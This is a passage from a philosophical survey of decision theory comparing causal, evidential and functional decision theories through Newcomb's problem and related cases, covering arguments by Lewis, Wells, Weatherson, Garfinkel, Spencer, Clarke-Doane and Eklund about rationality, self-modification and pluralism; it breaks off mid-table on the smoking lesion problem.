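Euclid's geometry and Lobachevsky's give different angle sums for the same triangle, so measuring a large enough triangle with good enough instruments could show that one of them does not describe physical space. CDT and EDT make no such predictions. They rank an agent's options using probabilities that she supplies.

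This is a problem for anyone who wants to use different decision theories in different environments. Lobachevsky's geometry implies nothing about flat surfaces, so people can use it in one place and Euclid's in another without contradiction. But CDT implies that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is irrational, and EDT implies that it is rational, even when the case is fully described. Someone who assigns Newcomb's problem to EDT is therefore saying that CDT is false, since CDT is meant to cover that problem too.

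In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis traces the disagreement to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers find it convincing that if they take one box, they will be millionaires. Two-boxers find it convincing that if they took only one box, they would be $1,000 poorer than they will be after taking both. A person can accept both conditionals and still not know which to act on.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

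One-boxers also argue from results, and Lewis took his title from their taunt: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? Ahmed and Price (2011) give a careful version of this argument in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*. Everyone can see in advance that one-boxers make more on average than two-boxers, so CDT commits its followers to an option they know does worse on average, and they can't blame bad luck for their lower winnings. Ahmed and Price conclude that if everyone knows a strategy will do better on average, it is rational to play it.

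The standard reply, from Gibbard and Harper (1978) in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, is that someone good at predicting behaviour can choose to reward people for being irrational, and irrational people will then do well. Lewis agreed, saying that by the time he chose, there was no million for him to take because the riches were "reserved for the irrational". He called this *pre-rewarding*, since the predictor fills the box before anyone chooses and the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

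Lewis then asked whether one-boxers at least had to accept that a predictor can enrich the irrational, whichever theory of rationality is true. He concluded, with regret, that they did not. Suppose the predictor announces that she will now leave the million only for people she predicts will make the choice EDT counts as irrational. Let a be the agent's probability that the million is there if the agent takes one box, and b the agent's probability that it is there if the agent takes both. EDT favours one box when a is greater than b + 0.001.

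- If EDT favours both boxes, taking one is irrational, so the predictor rewards it. Then a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, which means that EDT favours one box.
- If EDT favours one box, taking both is irrational, so the predictor rewards that. Then b is close to 1 and a is close to 0, which means that EDT favours both.
- If the two options tie, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. Both a and b are then close to 0, so taking both wins by the visible $1,000 and there is no tie.

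All three cases are contradictory, so no predictor could carry out the announced policy. If the predictor convinces people that she will reward a choice, EDT recommends that choice. Some people suggested to Lewis that the first case was possible if the agent was already certain that she would take both boxes, because the quantity *a* would then be undefined. Lewis answered that someone who is certain what she will do is no longer deliberating.

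An evidentialist can therefore never be in Lewis's position of knowing that the choice she considers irrational will pay. Lewis called the outcome a standoff because each side can consistently keep its view of what the one-boxers' money proves. *Richness and rationality* (Bales 2018) also concludes that the argument leaves the dispute unresolved.

### Who had the chance to be rich

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), thinks CDT's defenders can do better than a standoff. He first rejects the simplest version of the one-boxers' argument, which assumes that the rational option is the one with the highest expected return. In Newcomb's problem, an option's expected return is the value EDT assigns to it, so this assumption amounts to assuming EDT. In a more persuasive version, the argument starts from the fact that followers of EDT leave richer than followers of CDT, and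 supposedly the best explanation is that EDT gives better advice.

Wells tests this with a variant he calls *Bluecomb*, in which a reliable observer puts the million in the opaque box if the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually makes $1,000,000. Green, who doesn't, takes both and usually makes $1,000. Nobody should conclude that Blue chooses well. He could have had another $1,000 each time, and Green could not have done any better. (EDT agrees. A player who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the box from her choice, so EDT recommends taking both.)

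Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on a brain scan, and that one-boxers tend to have some neural property that two-boxers lack. Wells argues that this property plays the same role as blue eyes, because people who have it get a chance at the million much more often than people who lack it. Schwarz makes a similar point with a dinner party where the host offers a five-star menu to guests who have endorsed CDT, and a choice of rotten rat meat or stale bread to guests who have endorsed EDT. The CDT guests eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT because the two groups chose from different menus.

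In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe complains that it isn't fair to compare her winnings with those of Erica, a one-boxer who had more money in front of her. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier round in which both boxes were transparent. That round is awkward for followers of EDT, who also take both boxes in it and usually end up poor. If they reply that there was no million for them to take, they are using Lewis's defence of two-boxing.

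One-boxers can answer that eye colour has nothing to do with how people decide, whereas the forecast is about the decision itself. The cases do differ in this way, but the two sides disagree about whether the difference matters. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed gives a different argument against the defence. He discusses cases, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which someone makes a choice unaided while a bystander stands ready to force the same choice if he foresees a different one. Many philosophers say that the person had no opportunity to choose otherwise, even though the bystander never did anything. Ahmed argues that anyone who says this cannot also say that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. Defenders of CDT can avoid this conclusion by denying that an idle bystander takes away anyone's opportunities.

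### A contest with equal opportunities

If unequal opportunities distort the comparison in Newcomb's problem, a problem with equal opportunities should allow a fair comparison. Frank Arntzenius had already proposed a case in which EDT's followers predictably do worse. Ahmed and Price objected that it was incoherent and that it averaged over the wrong set of acts. Wells also thinks Arntzenius's argument fails, and offers a replacement.

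A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player has to take the box, but she can choose to take it free or to pay $3,000 for it. Paying looks pointless, since the contents are the same either way. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the player will pay, and then sets a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and the forecast is that she will take it free, the light goes on.
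- If the box holds the bill and the forecast is that she will pay, the light stays off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another coin to decide.

The player can look at the light before choosing, or spend $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

Suppose that the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If the player pays, the predictor must have forecast that she would. The light would then have stayed off if the box held a bill, so it must hold the cheque, and she gains $3,000. If she takes the box free, the predictor must have forecast that instead. Under this forecast, the light always comes on if the box holds the cheque, but only half the time if it holds the bill, so the cheque is twice as likely. Her expected gain is 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000, or $2,667. Similar reasoning gives the values when the light is off.

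| | EDT's value for paying $3,000 | EDT's value for taking the box free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

So whatever the light shows, EDT recommends paying $3,000 for something the player could have had free. Players who do this lose $2,000 a round on average. A follower of EDT can foresee that, so she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box free, for an average loss of $1,000. A follower of CDT looks at the light, ignores it and takes the box free, for an average gain of $1,000.

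Everyone in this game has the same chance of finding a cheque, so Wells concludes that the better explanation of the gap in earnings is that CDT gives better advice. An evidentialist might blame her losses on being unable to bind herself in advance to ignore the light. If she could, EDT would recommend doing so, and she would earn as much as anyone. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either, so this inability can't explain why evidentialists do worse.

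Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has found such a problem. He derives four decision problems from the example and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, reports Ahmed's objection that the players being compared have different evidence about what will happen, because at the first stage one expects to follow EDT later and the other expects to follow CDT. Weatherson answers that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full. If different expectations make a comparison unfair, the original argument for EDT is unfair too. This reply seems right, so evidentialists have little to gain from Ahmed's objection.

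Weatherson also has an example of his own that avoids the objection. A player sees how a fair coin lands, but a demon doesn't. She says "up" or "down", and the demon guesses the result. He wants to guess correctly, and he has already predicted, almost perfectly, what she would say for heads and for tails. If her word surprises him or tells him nothing, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

| Coin | She says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
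|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, any sensible player says "up". On tails, her payoff depends on what the demon predicted. If he predicted that she would say "up" on tails as well, he guesses at random, so "up" is worth 34 and "down" is worth 22. If he predicted "down", he takes "up" to mean heads, so "up" is worth 40 and "down" is worth 44. EDT recommends "down" because it in effect compares the two cases in which the prediction is right, where "up" is worth 34 and "down" is worth 44.

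Neither word is better against both predictions. Weatherson finds that causal decision theorists give four different verdicts on cases like this, so he regards CDT as a family of theories. Anyone who says that CDT is true therefore has to say which version they mean. One version, defended by J. Dmitri Gallow, adds up the two values for each word and recommends "up", which totals 74 against 66 for the other word.

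A follower of EDT reveals how the coin landed, and receives 40 on heads and 44 on tails, or 42 on average. A follower of Gallow's theory always says "up", so the demon has to guess. She averages 220 on heads and 34 on tails, or 127 overall. On tails the two players have the same evidence and make different choices, so Ahmed's complaint doesn't apply.

If the prize of 400 were only 50, the follower of Gallow's theory would average 39.5, less than the follower of EDT. But that prize is available only on heads, when both players say "up" anyway. The theories disagree about what to do on tails, so a prize that has no bearing on that choice determines which theory has the richer followers. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot consistently use average riches to argue against CDT. He leaves open whether defenders of FDT can, since they evaluate whole plans. His argument also does not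 refute Greene's proposal to judge theories by their followers' success.

### What to do and what to become

Defenders of CDT have a second way to explain why its followers sometimes do badly. They can distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which is a standard for which choice is rational, from a *decision procedure*, which is a method for making choices. The two can differ, as they do in ethics. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating, because calculating takes time and effort and others distrust people who do it.

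Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, applied the distinction to decision theory in November 2019, in the discussion under Shlegeris's online question-and-answer thread, *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on FDT. Garfinkel observed that when philosophers discuss CDT, they usually mean a claim about what makes a decision rational, whereas AI safety researchers usually seemed to him to mean a procedure that someone might build into a machine. Someone who accepts the claim thinks it rational to do whatever has the best effects, and that may mean building a machine that follows a different procedure.

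The difference is easiest to see in an agent who follows CDT and can modify herself. She will face Newcomb's problem next week, and a perfect predictor will scan her brain tomorrow. If she stays as she is, the scan will reveal a two-boxer and she will get $1,000. If she turns herself into a one-boxer today, she will get $1,000,000. The change causes her to be $999,000 richer, so CDT recommends it.

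If the scan took place yesterday, the change can't affect what is in the box. It would only make her leave behind the $1,000 she would otherwise have taken, so CDT recommends against it. When she doesn't know whether the scan has happened, let r be her probability that it is still to come:

expected gain from changing = r × 999,000 − (1 − r) × 1,000 = 1,000,000r − 1,000

She should change if r is greater than 0.001. Copies of the agent raise the same issue. Suppose she will play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself that someone makes tomorrow. If she turns herself into a cooperator today, the copy will be one too, and her payoff rises from $1,000 to $1,000,000. If the copy already exists, the change would cost her $1,000, because the copy's choice would stay the same.

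CDT's advice about what to become therefore depends on the environment, even on the date when a predictor scans the agent. But the advice always follows from the same standard, which is to do what will cause the best results. Defenders of CDT and EDT can both accept every fact about which procedures do well in which environments, including the fact that one-boxers will do well wherever predictors have yet to examine them. A survey of those facts would be useful to anyone designing an agent, but it wouldn't show which criterion is correct.

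The criteria do not always agree about which procedure to adopt. A follower of EDT would turn herself into a one-boxer even if the predictor had scanned her yesterday, since becoming one would be evidence that the predictor had foreseen it. Garfinkel thought the rival criteria would all recommend building machines that one-box and cooperate with their twins, but he later became less sure that they agreed in every case.

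The distinction between criteria and procedures does not refute FDT either. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a procedure and two criteria as rivals. A commenter who defended MIRI's work replied that its researchers care mainly about the criterion. Garfinkel himself formulated a criterion they might accept, under which an act is rational only if it comes from the procedure that would have produced the most expected value over the agent's lifetime. That criterion contradicts CDT, and no survey of procedures could refute either criterion.

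### A criterion that recommends its own replacement

The same commenter argued that CDT's recommendation to change oneself counts against CDT as a criterion. An agent who follows the recommendation has to stop using CDT altogether, even when she considers which procedure to follow, rather than just adopt a rule of thumb that helps her meet CDT's standard. Otherwise she will keep doing badly by that standard, as will an agent who can't modify herself. According to this objection, if a theory recommends that people stop following it, they have no reason to let it guide them in the first place.

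The commenter also found the replacement ugly. The modified agent cooperates with copies made after the change and refuses blackmailers who study her after it, but she defects against earlier copies and pays blackmailers who studied her earlier. The commenter saw no principled reason to treat the two groups differently, and asked why she shouldn't adopt a theory like FDT instead. Causal decision theorists do have a reason, because they think rational choice is about influence, and a change made today can influence only what happens later.

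Garfinkel answered the main objection by arguing that a criterion can be *self-effacing*, meaning that it sometimes recommends following something else, without being false. Few moral philosophers think utilitarianism is refuted merely because people might produce more happiness by not thinking like utilitarians. Parfit defended the possibility of self-effacing theories at length in *Reasons and Persons*.

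CDT also still guides the agent whenever she has a choice. Before the scan it recommends becoming a one-boxer, and if she reaches the boxes unchanged, it recommends taking both. A drawback of this position is that if she does change and then takes one box, CDT's defenders must call that choice irrational, even though they hold that she was rational to become a one-boxer.

CDT isn't the only theory with this feature, although the commenter thought its rivals endorsed themselves. Wells points out that, by EDT's own standard, an evidentialist in his game with the light should guarantee that she will follow CDT if she can, since this would save her the $2,000 fee. He finds this troubling because nothing in the game would make her irrational, deprive her of information or change what she values. Schwarz points out that an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent for a world where someone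 is set to punish such agents, though FDT's defenders would call that environment unfair.

Self-effacement may still count against CDT, and Garfinkel accepted that it does. He weighed it against a principle he called "Don't Make Things Worse", which is very similar to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs. He thought that no criterion can both satisfy this principle and avoid self-effacement. He gave the principle more weight, but his only reason was intuition, and he described his preference for CDT as tentative.

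The commenter objected that a general policy of obeying "Don't Make Things Worse" makes things worse, because predictors penalise agents who have that policy. Garfinkel replied that this restated the point that CDT is self-effacing, which he had already granted.

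## The case that no single theory is correct even in a known environment

Garfinkel's preference for CDT rested on an intuition, and one-boxers have opposing intuitions. Some philosophers respond to this kind of deadlock by denying that a single theory has to be correct. They think the difficulty remains even when an agent knows everything about the world she is in, so their view differs from the claim that CDT suits some worlds and EDT suits others.

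### Two ways to read a conditional

Lewis noticed that one-boxers and two-boxers find different conditionals convincing. In papers from 1981 and 1985, the philosopher Terence Horgan argued that the two sides interpret the same conditionals by different standards. On Lewis's account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if, among the worlds where A is true, B is true in those most like the actual world. But worlds can resemble each other in different respects, and ordinary speech leaves open which respects count most.

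Suppose someone takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. There are two standards for judging whether she would have got a million if she had taken only the opaque box. One keeps the past as it was and changes only her choice, so the box is still empty and she would have got nothing. The other keeps the prediction correct and changes the past to fit, so the box would have been full. Philosophers call this second standard a *backtracking* reading. People use it without confusion when they say, "If she were at work today, she would have got over her flu."

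Each side can defend its own standard for decisions. One-boxers argue that because the predictor is almost certainly right, the agent should compare the two possibilities in which the forecast matches the choice. Two-boxers say she should compare possibilities in which the money is in the same place, since it is already in place when she chooses. Horgan at first favoured the backtracking standard. He later concluded that neither argument has any force for someone who does not already accept the standard it supports, and called this a stalemate.

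Horgan's view differs from the environment-relative one because the two sides can agree on everything about the predictor and still read the conditionals differently, so more information about it would not settle their dispute. But a stalemate between arguments doesn't show that there is no right answer. Lewis thought the argument about riches ended in a standoff, and he still recommended taking both boxes.

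### An indeterminate word

Bales (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, makes the stronger claim that "rationally permissible" is indeterminate, with EDT and CDT each corresponding to one way of making it precise. The word "red" is indeterminate in a similar way. If a paint sample is on the border between red and orange, we can make "red" precise so that it includes the sample or so that it doesn't, and both ways fit how people use the word. It is then indeterminate whether the sample is red, and looking more carefully wouldn't settle it.

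If Bales is right, taking the umbrella is determinately permissible, because EDT and CDT both recommend it. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is permissible on one sharpening and impermissible on the other, and so is taking both boxes. On the environment-relative view, permissibility depends on the world and is determinate once the world is specified. Bales's indeterminacy remains even when everyone agrees on what is in the boxes and how the predictor works.

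An agent who accepts this still has to choose. She might decide that either option will do, since neither is determinately wrong. Or she might add up the values that the two sharpenings assign to each option. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, one-boxing is $979,000 better according to EDT and two-boxing is $1,000 better according to CDT, so the sum favours one-boxing by $978,000. But then she has adopted a new rule that ranks her options by a single number, and a two-boxer can ask why she should follow that rule.

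### Different standards on different occasions

Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, holds that decision problems have determinate answers but drops the assumption that a single quantity, such as EDT's or CDT's expected value, always explains them. He argues from a series of cases. He is convinced that the agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, so he rejects EDT. His case against CDT involves a reliable predictor called the Frustrater. The agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The Frustrater has put $100 in box B if he predicted that she would take A, and $100 in A if he predicted B. If he predicted the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

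The two boxes always hold $100 between them, so whatever the agent believes, CDT gives at least one of them an expected value of $50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope. But someone who takes either box will almost certainly find it empty, and Spencer thinks she should take the envelope.

In the next case, one of two boxes, white and black, holds $100. The agent gets whatever is in the box she points to, and an extra $5 if she points with her right hand. A predictor has tried to put the money in the box she won't choose. He scanned only the half of her brain that controls her right side, so his predictions are 90% reliable if she uses her right hand and no better than chance if she uses her left.

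| | If the chosen box holds $100 | If it is empty | Average, given the predictor's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right hand | $105 | $5 | $15 |
| Left hand | $100 | $0 | $50 |

An agent gets $5 more for pointing to a box with her right hand than for pointing to the same box with her left, wherever the money is. Spencer nevertheless judges that she should use her left hand, which means that choosing a dominated option can be rational.

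He then removes the black box from her options and changes nothing else. Pointing to the white box with her right hand now dominates her only alternative, as two-boxing does in Newcomb's problem, so Spencer says she should use her right hand. But for most quantities, how two things compare doesn't depend on what else is available. If one person in a room is taller than another, she is still taller after everyone else leaves. No quantity of this kind can rank the left hand above the right when there are four options and the right above the left when only two remain. The expected values that CDT and EDT use are both of this kind, so neither can be the general standard.

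If Spencer is right, the familiar representation theorems, including Joyce's, also fail, because their conditions imply that removing options never makes a permissible choice impermissible. The environment-relative view would then lose its best evidence that EDT and CDT are two ways of completing the same sound core.

Some quantities depend on the whole set of options. Under one rule, for example, an agent should prefer choices that still look best by CDT's standard when she supposes she has made them. Spencer objects with a case in which a reliable predictor has put money under three shells.

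| Prediction | Shell A | Shell B | Shell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses A | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| She chooses B | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| She chooses C | $0 | $10 | $9 |

If she supposes she has chosen B, C looks better, and vice versa. Only A passes the test, so under the rule she always takes $5, although B or C would almost certainly get her $9.

Counterexamples like this one can't refute every single-quantity theory, because anyone with a complete list of the right answers could define a quantity that equals 1 for permissible options and 0 for the rest. Spencer objects that nobody could explain why maximising such a quantity would make a choice rational. His own explanation of rational choice starts from the idea that only the realisation of value matters fundamentally. On that view, the right standard for an agent is the one that best promotes value among those that can guide her.

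Guidance matters because an agent can't always follow the best standard. Suppose she knows that, of three closed boxes, the middle one holds $9, one of the others holds $10, and the third is empty. The best standard would be to take the box with the most money, but she doesn't know which box that is, so she should take the $9. Spencer proves that, among standards that depend only on her beliefs and desires, CDT's expected value promotes value best. But it can guide her only if some option has the highest value both before and after she supposes that she has chosen it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem meets this condition. No option does with the Frustrater, so Spencer applies a different standard, which lets the agent stop holding recent events fixed, going further back in time until some option meets the condition. Once she no longer holds the prediction fixed, the Frustrater's two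 boxes are worth almost nothing and the envelope has the highest value.

So the right standard can depend on what the agent expects herself to do. Someone in front of the three shells who is confident she will choose A can follow CDT, which tells her to choose A. Someone who expects to choose B can't follow CDT, and Spencer says she is not permitted to choose A. The predictor, the shells and the payoffs are the same for both. The environment-relative view can't explain that difference unless it counts an agent's opinions about herself as part of her environment.

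An evidentialist has little reason to give up her theory in response. EDT already recommends the envelope and the left hand, so those cases count only against CDT. The argument against EDT depends on two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which is usually defended on the grounds that it dominates one-boxing. Spencer can't rely on dominance in general, since he thinks it fails when the agent has two hands and two boxes. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells instead argue for two-boxing from guidance and the maximisation of actual value. An evidentialist can reject this argument too, but it gives two-boxers a reason that the cases with the Frustrater don't undermine.

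Spencer's pluralism is also milder than its name suggests. It has several standards, but a single principle determines which one applies. In Newcomb's problem, that is always the standard that recommends taking both boxes, so one-boxers are wrong on this view.

### "Ought" and "ought*"

Spencer relies on judgments about what is "rationally required" in imaginary cases. Clarke-Doane objects to this method in general, arguing that trusting the concepts we happen to have inherited is no safer than trusting our inherited beliefs. Studying cases carefully may show what people mean by "rational" without settling whether to do what is rational in that sense. His argument begins with the parallel postulate.

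In pure mathematics, once someone has said which kind of line they mean, no question remains about whether the parallel postulate is true. This holds even if lines exist independently of human minds, since both Euclidean and non-Euclidean lines may exist. Clarke-Doane calls an area of inquiry *pluralist* if it has many concepts of the same general kind, all of them true of something, whatever anyone thinks or says. He argues that set theory and logic are probably pluralist too.

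He then asks what would happen if ethics were. Suppose someone in a fully described situation ought to kill one person to save five. We can define another concept, "ought*", on which she ought* not to do it. Suppose also that both concepts refer to equally real features of her options. She can know all of this and still wonder whether to do what she ought to do or what she ought* to do. A geometer who knows about both kinds of line can still ask which kind to use, but that is a question about how to act, and she would learn nothing new about lines by answering it.

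The argument grew out of an earlier one by Horgan and Mark Timmons. They imagined a twin Earth where "good" refers to what certain duties require, whereas on Earth it refers to what has the best consequences. Even so, the two populations seem to disagree about how to live. Horgan and Timmons concluded that certain theories about the meaning of "good" must be false. Clarke-Doane (2024) uses the example differently in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*. He says that even if both populations meant the same thing by "ought", knowing what they ought to do would not settle what to do.

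If "ought" and "ought*" are equally real, what is the person still wondering about? Clarke-Doane considers and rejects several suggestions.

- She might be asking which of the two is the genuine "ought". But "ought" trivially means ought. An expert on language could confirm which property her word picks out, and she would still wonder whether to be guided by that property.
- She might be asking about some further evaluative fact, such as what she has most reason to do. But we can define "reason*" too, and the question comes back.
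- She might be asking which concept reflects the basic structure of reality. But being closer to fundamental physics does not make a property a better guide to action. If "basic" instead means that people ought to use the concept, we can ask whether they ought* to.
- She might be asking about a fact that no one can put into words. If such facts have nothing like the structure of sentences, it is unclear how two people who say opposite things could disagree about them. If they do have that structure, they can have rivals as well.
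- She might be asking what follows from her own practical point of view, as philosophers called constructivists propose. But she could just as well consult a slightly different point of view.

Clarke-Doane concludes that she is asking what to do, rather than asking about any fact. He takes this sense of "what to do" from Allan Gibbard, who also helped to develop CDT. He calls hers a *practical question*, whose answer is a decision.

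Clarke-Doane supports the conclusion with a rule of logic called weakening. If a conclusion follows from one premise, it still follows when we add another. If "she ought to kill the one" settled whether to do it, adding "she ought* not to" could not reopen the question. It does reopen the question, so the original premise had not settled it. Clarke-Doane admits that the rule does not strictly apply here, because a decision cannot be true or false.

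He thinks pluralism about what to do, with a rival "what to do*", makes no sense, because a person can do only one thing. Two mathematicians can each study their own kind of line, but nobody can both kill someone and refrain from killing them.

### One box or two

Clarke-Doane's main examples are moral, but he does not limit the argument to morality. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), he counts possibility and logic among the subjects that resemble mathematics, and prudential reasoning, which concerns what serves an agent's own interests, among those that resemble morality. Newcomb's problem is usually about prudence, since the agent wants only to end up with more money.

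His argument applies easily to it. Call a choice *E-rational* if EDT recommends it and *C-rational* if CDT does. The agent knows that taking one box is E-rational, that taking both is C-rational, how accurate the predictor is and how the forecasts work. If pluralism is true of rationality, neither property is more real than the other. She still doesn't know whether to take the second box, and she can't take one box in the evidential sense and two in the causal sense. If she asks which choice is "really" rational, she may learn how English speakers use the word, but on Bales's view their usage doesn't settle which choice is rational.

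Facts about the agent's environment don't settle what she should do either. Even if everyone agreed to call a choice rational when it comes from the theory whose followers do best in that environment, a two-boxer could define "rational*" as whatever brings the most money given what the boxes already hold. The agent would still have to decide whether to do what is rational or what is rational*, and studying the predictor further would not help her decide.

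Clarke-Doane suggests in his replies that moral disagreement may persist because people differ over what to do rather than over a truth they are all seeking. If they were seeking a truth, he says, we might expect them to become agnostic. The same explanation would fit one-boxers and two-boxers well, since they agree on every payoff and have argued since 1969.

### Can someone know what she ought to do and still wonder?

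In *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, Berry questions whether anyone could be in the state of mind that Clarke-Doane describes. Perhaps someone who accepts that she ought to do something, but does not intend to do it, does not fully understand "ought" unless she suffers from weakness of will or inner conflict. Learning about "ought*" might make someone think again, but she would then be reconsidering what she ought to do, not wondering whether to act on an answer she already has. Likewise, a one-boxer who begins to doubt after reading Lewis may simply have become less sure that one-boxing is rational.

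Clarke-Doane has a possible answer to Berry's objection, though he does not offer it as a reply to Berry. He thinks people ordinarily use "ought to be done" to settle what to do, not to describe a property. If so, he can accept Berry's point about the word. Someone who sincerely says "I ought to take one box" has already formed an intention, and that intention settles the matter. The evidence about ordinary usage then fits both views. But Berry's objection does show that the argument needs an "ought" that only describes, and many people who believe in facts about rationality will say that their "ought" does more than describe.

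The philosopher Sarah McGrath objects that facts can settle practical questions, since a fact about what will happen settles what to expect. Clarke-Doane replies that even this requires a step from what is the case to what to believe. A person can accept the premises of a valid argument and still ask whether to reason by classical logic or by a rival logic that rejects the inference.

McGrath also suggests that "ought" may have no possible rivals. Clarke-Doane answers that his argument doesn't need rivals. Even if there is only one set of evaluative properties, a person can ask whether to consult them at all. Someone who sees a drowning child needs to know that the child is in danger and that she can help, but she doesn't need to check that helping would be good. In Newcomb's problem, an agent could likewise consider the money and the predictor without asking which choice is "rational". This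 reply makes the argument depend less on pluralism, but it also makes it less like the geometric case, which depends on there being several kinds of line.

### Which rivals matter?

Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, accepts that a plurality of evaluative concepts could raise a serious problem, but he thinks Clarke-Doane has described it badly. He defines "ought+" as applying to everything a person ought to do except helping someone cross the street on a Thursday. This is a perfectly good property, yet nobody who learns of it begins to wonder whether to help people cross the street on Thursdays, so a rival concept can exist without reopening any question.

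Decision theory has equally idle rivals, such as a rule that agrees with CDT except on Thursdays. Something has to distinguish EDT from these. Eklund proposes that a rival matters if it has the same *normative role* as our "ought", meaning that speakers use it in deliberation as we do, and do so because of what the word means in their language. If another community's "ought" plays this role but applies to different acts, there seems to be a real question about whose concept to use. The question is hard to state, though, because we ought to use ours, they ought* to use theirs, and any neutral wording seems to raise a different question.

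This makes it less clear that Newcomb's problem is an example. One-boxers and two-boxers may have two concepts with the same role, or they may share one concept of rationality and disagree about which acts it applies to, in which case at least one side is mistaken. Eklund makes the same point about a community of utilitarians who let "maximises happiness" guide their choices. If it guides them only because they believe that maximising happiness is right, they do not have a rival concept of rightness. Decision theorists mostly argue as though they share a concept, since each side tries to show the other that it has misjudged what is rational. Clarke-Doane could use his reply to McGrath and say that the question stays open even if both sides share a concept.

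### Does having to choose make a question objective?

Clarke-Doane says that practical questions are objective in a way that the pure question about parallels is not, because they require a single answer. Berry asks why making a choice should commit anyone to this kind of objectivity. Her question concerns how people could know facts that exist independently of them. If those facts allow only one set of true beliefs, it looks like a coincidence that we hold that set. Pluralism removes the coincidence, since other beliefs would have been true of something else. Clarke-Doane thinks this solution is unavailable for practical questions, because people have to take a stand. Berry replies that people can take a stand without thinking that their own way of choosing fits the world especially well. On this view, an agent could take one box without believing that two-boxers have missed anything.

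Eklund similarly argues that although anyone who deliberates has to arrive at one answer, it does not follow that every rational person must arrive at the same one, or that any answer is correct. He says it would be a "howler" to infer from the need to choose that a correct choice exists, so he concludes that Clarke-Doane must mean something weaker by "objective". A footnote quotes Clarke-Doane equating an objective answer with a unique one. On that reading, Newcomb's problem is objective only in the sense that the agent must take either one box or two.

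Eklund also doubts that "what to do" escapes the puzzle. If an answer to it is anything less than a decision, there could be a rival "what to do*", and the question arises again. If an answer just is a decision, there can be no rival, but then Clarke-Doane seems to be repeating a familiar point, since many philosophers already accept that a person can conclude that she ought to do something and not be moved to do it. Clarke-Doane replies that his point is instead that her deliberation is incomplete until she has settled what to do. His later replies give the example of weakness of will, in which someone can feel moved to act without having settled on acting. This separates motivation from decision, but it doesn't show that a decision can be correct, and Clarke-Doane would agree that no fact makes a decision correct.

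The objections therefore weaken his claim about objectivity more than his claim that facts leave the choice open. Eklund even questions the contrast with geometry. Whether the parallel postulate holds for Euclidean lines is a clear question with one correct answer, however many other kinds of line exist. Similarly, it is a fact that EDT recommends taking one box. The two subjects differ because the geometer can stop there, while someone facing the choice must still decide whether to follow EDT.

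### The geometry model with and without the practical question

If Clarke-Doane is right, the comparison with geometry holds for decision theories but not for decisions. On his view, EDT and CDT can both be true, each of its own kind of rationality, just as two geometries can both be true of their own lines. Both can be true in the same environment, so this conclusion doesn't depend on differences between environments. The discovery of several consistent geometries ended the dispute over parallels, but accepting both decision theories doesn't end the dispute between them, because an agent facing Newcomb's problem still has to choose. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* says that nothing is left to dispute once someone has specified what they want from a theory, but Clarke-Doane could reply that whether to act on that specification is still open.

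If Berry or McGrath is right that facts about what a person ought to do can settle her deliberation, then Clarke-Doane is wrong, and there may be a fact that settles Newcomb's problem. That fact might be the same in every environment, as most defenders of CDT and EDT believe, or it might vary with the environment. Either way, Clarke-Doane's argument would not count against the environment-relative view, but its defenders would still have to show that such facts vary.

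Alternatively, there may be several equally good concepts of rationality and no further question about which to follow. Decision theory would then be like pure geometry, and one-boxers and two-boxers would mean different things by "rational". This would dissolve the dispute most completely, but it is the hardest of these outcomes to believe. Geometers who discover that they mean different things by "line" can carry on with their work, whereas an agent who discovers that "rational" has two meanings still has to decide whether to leave the $1,000 behind.

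## Whether fit to an environment can be judged without assuming a decision theory

Defenders of the environment-relative view want to claim, for example, that CDT fits a given environment. Checking such a claim requires a description of the environment and a measure of how well each theory does in it. If either already favours one theory, the check is circular, and followers of the other theories have no reason to accept its result.

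### One table for two problems

Yudkowsky and Soares give the smoking lesion problem the same stakes as Newcomb's problem. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. 99% of people with the lesion get the cancer, as do 1% of people without it. To make the statistics match exactly, suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Suppose also that half the players in Newcomb's problem take one box, and that the predictor is right about 99% of each group. A single table then describes both problems.

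| | Good background | Bad background |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | 49.5% of people, who get $1,000,000 | 0.5% of people, who get $0 |
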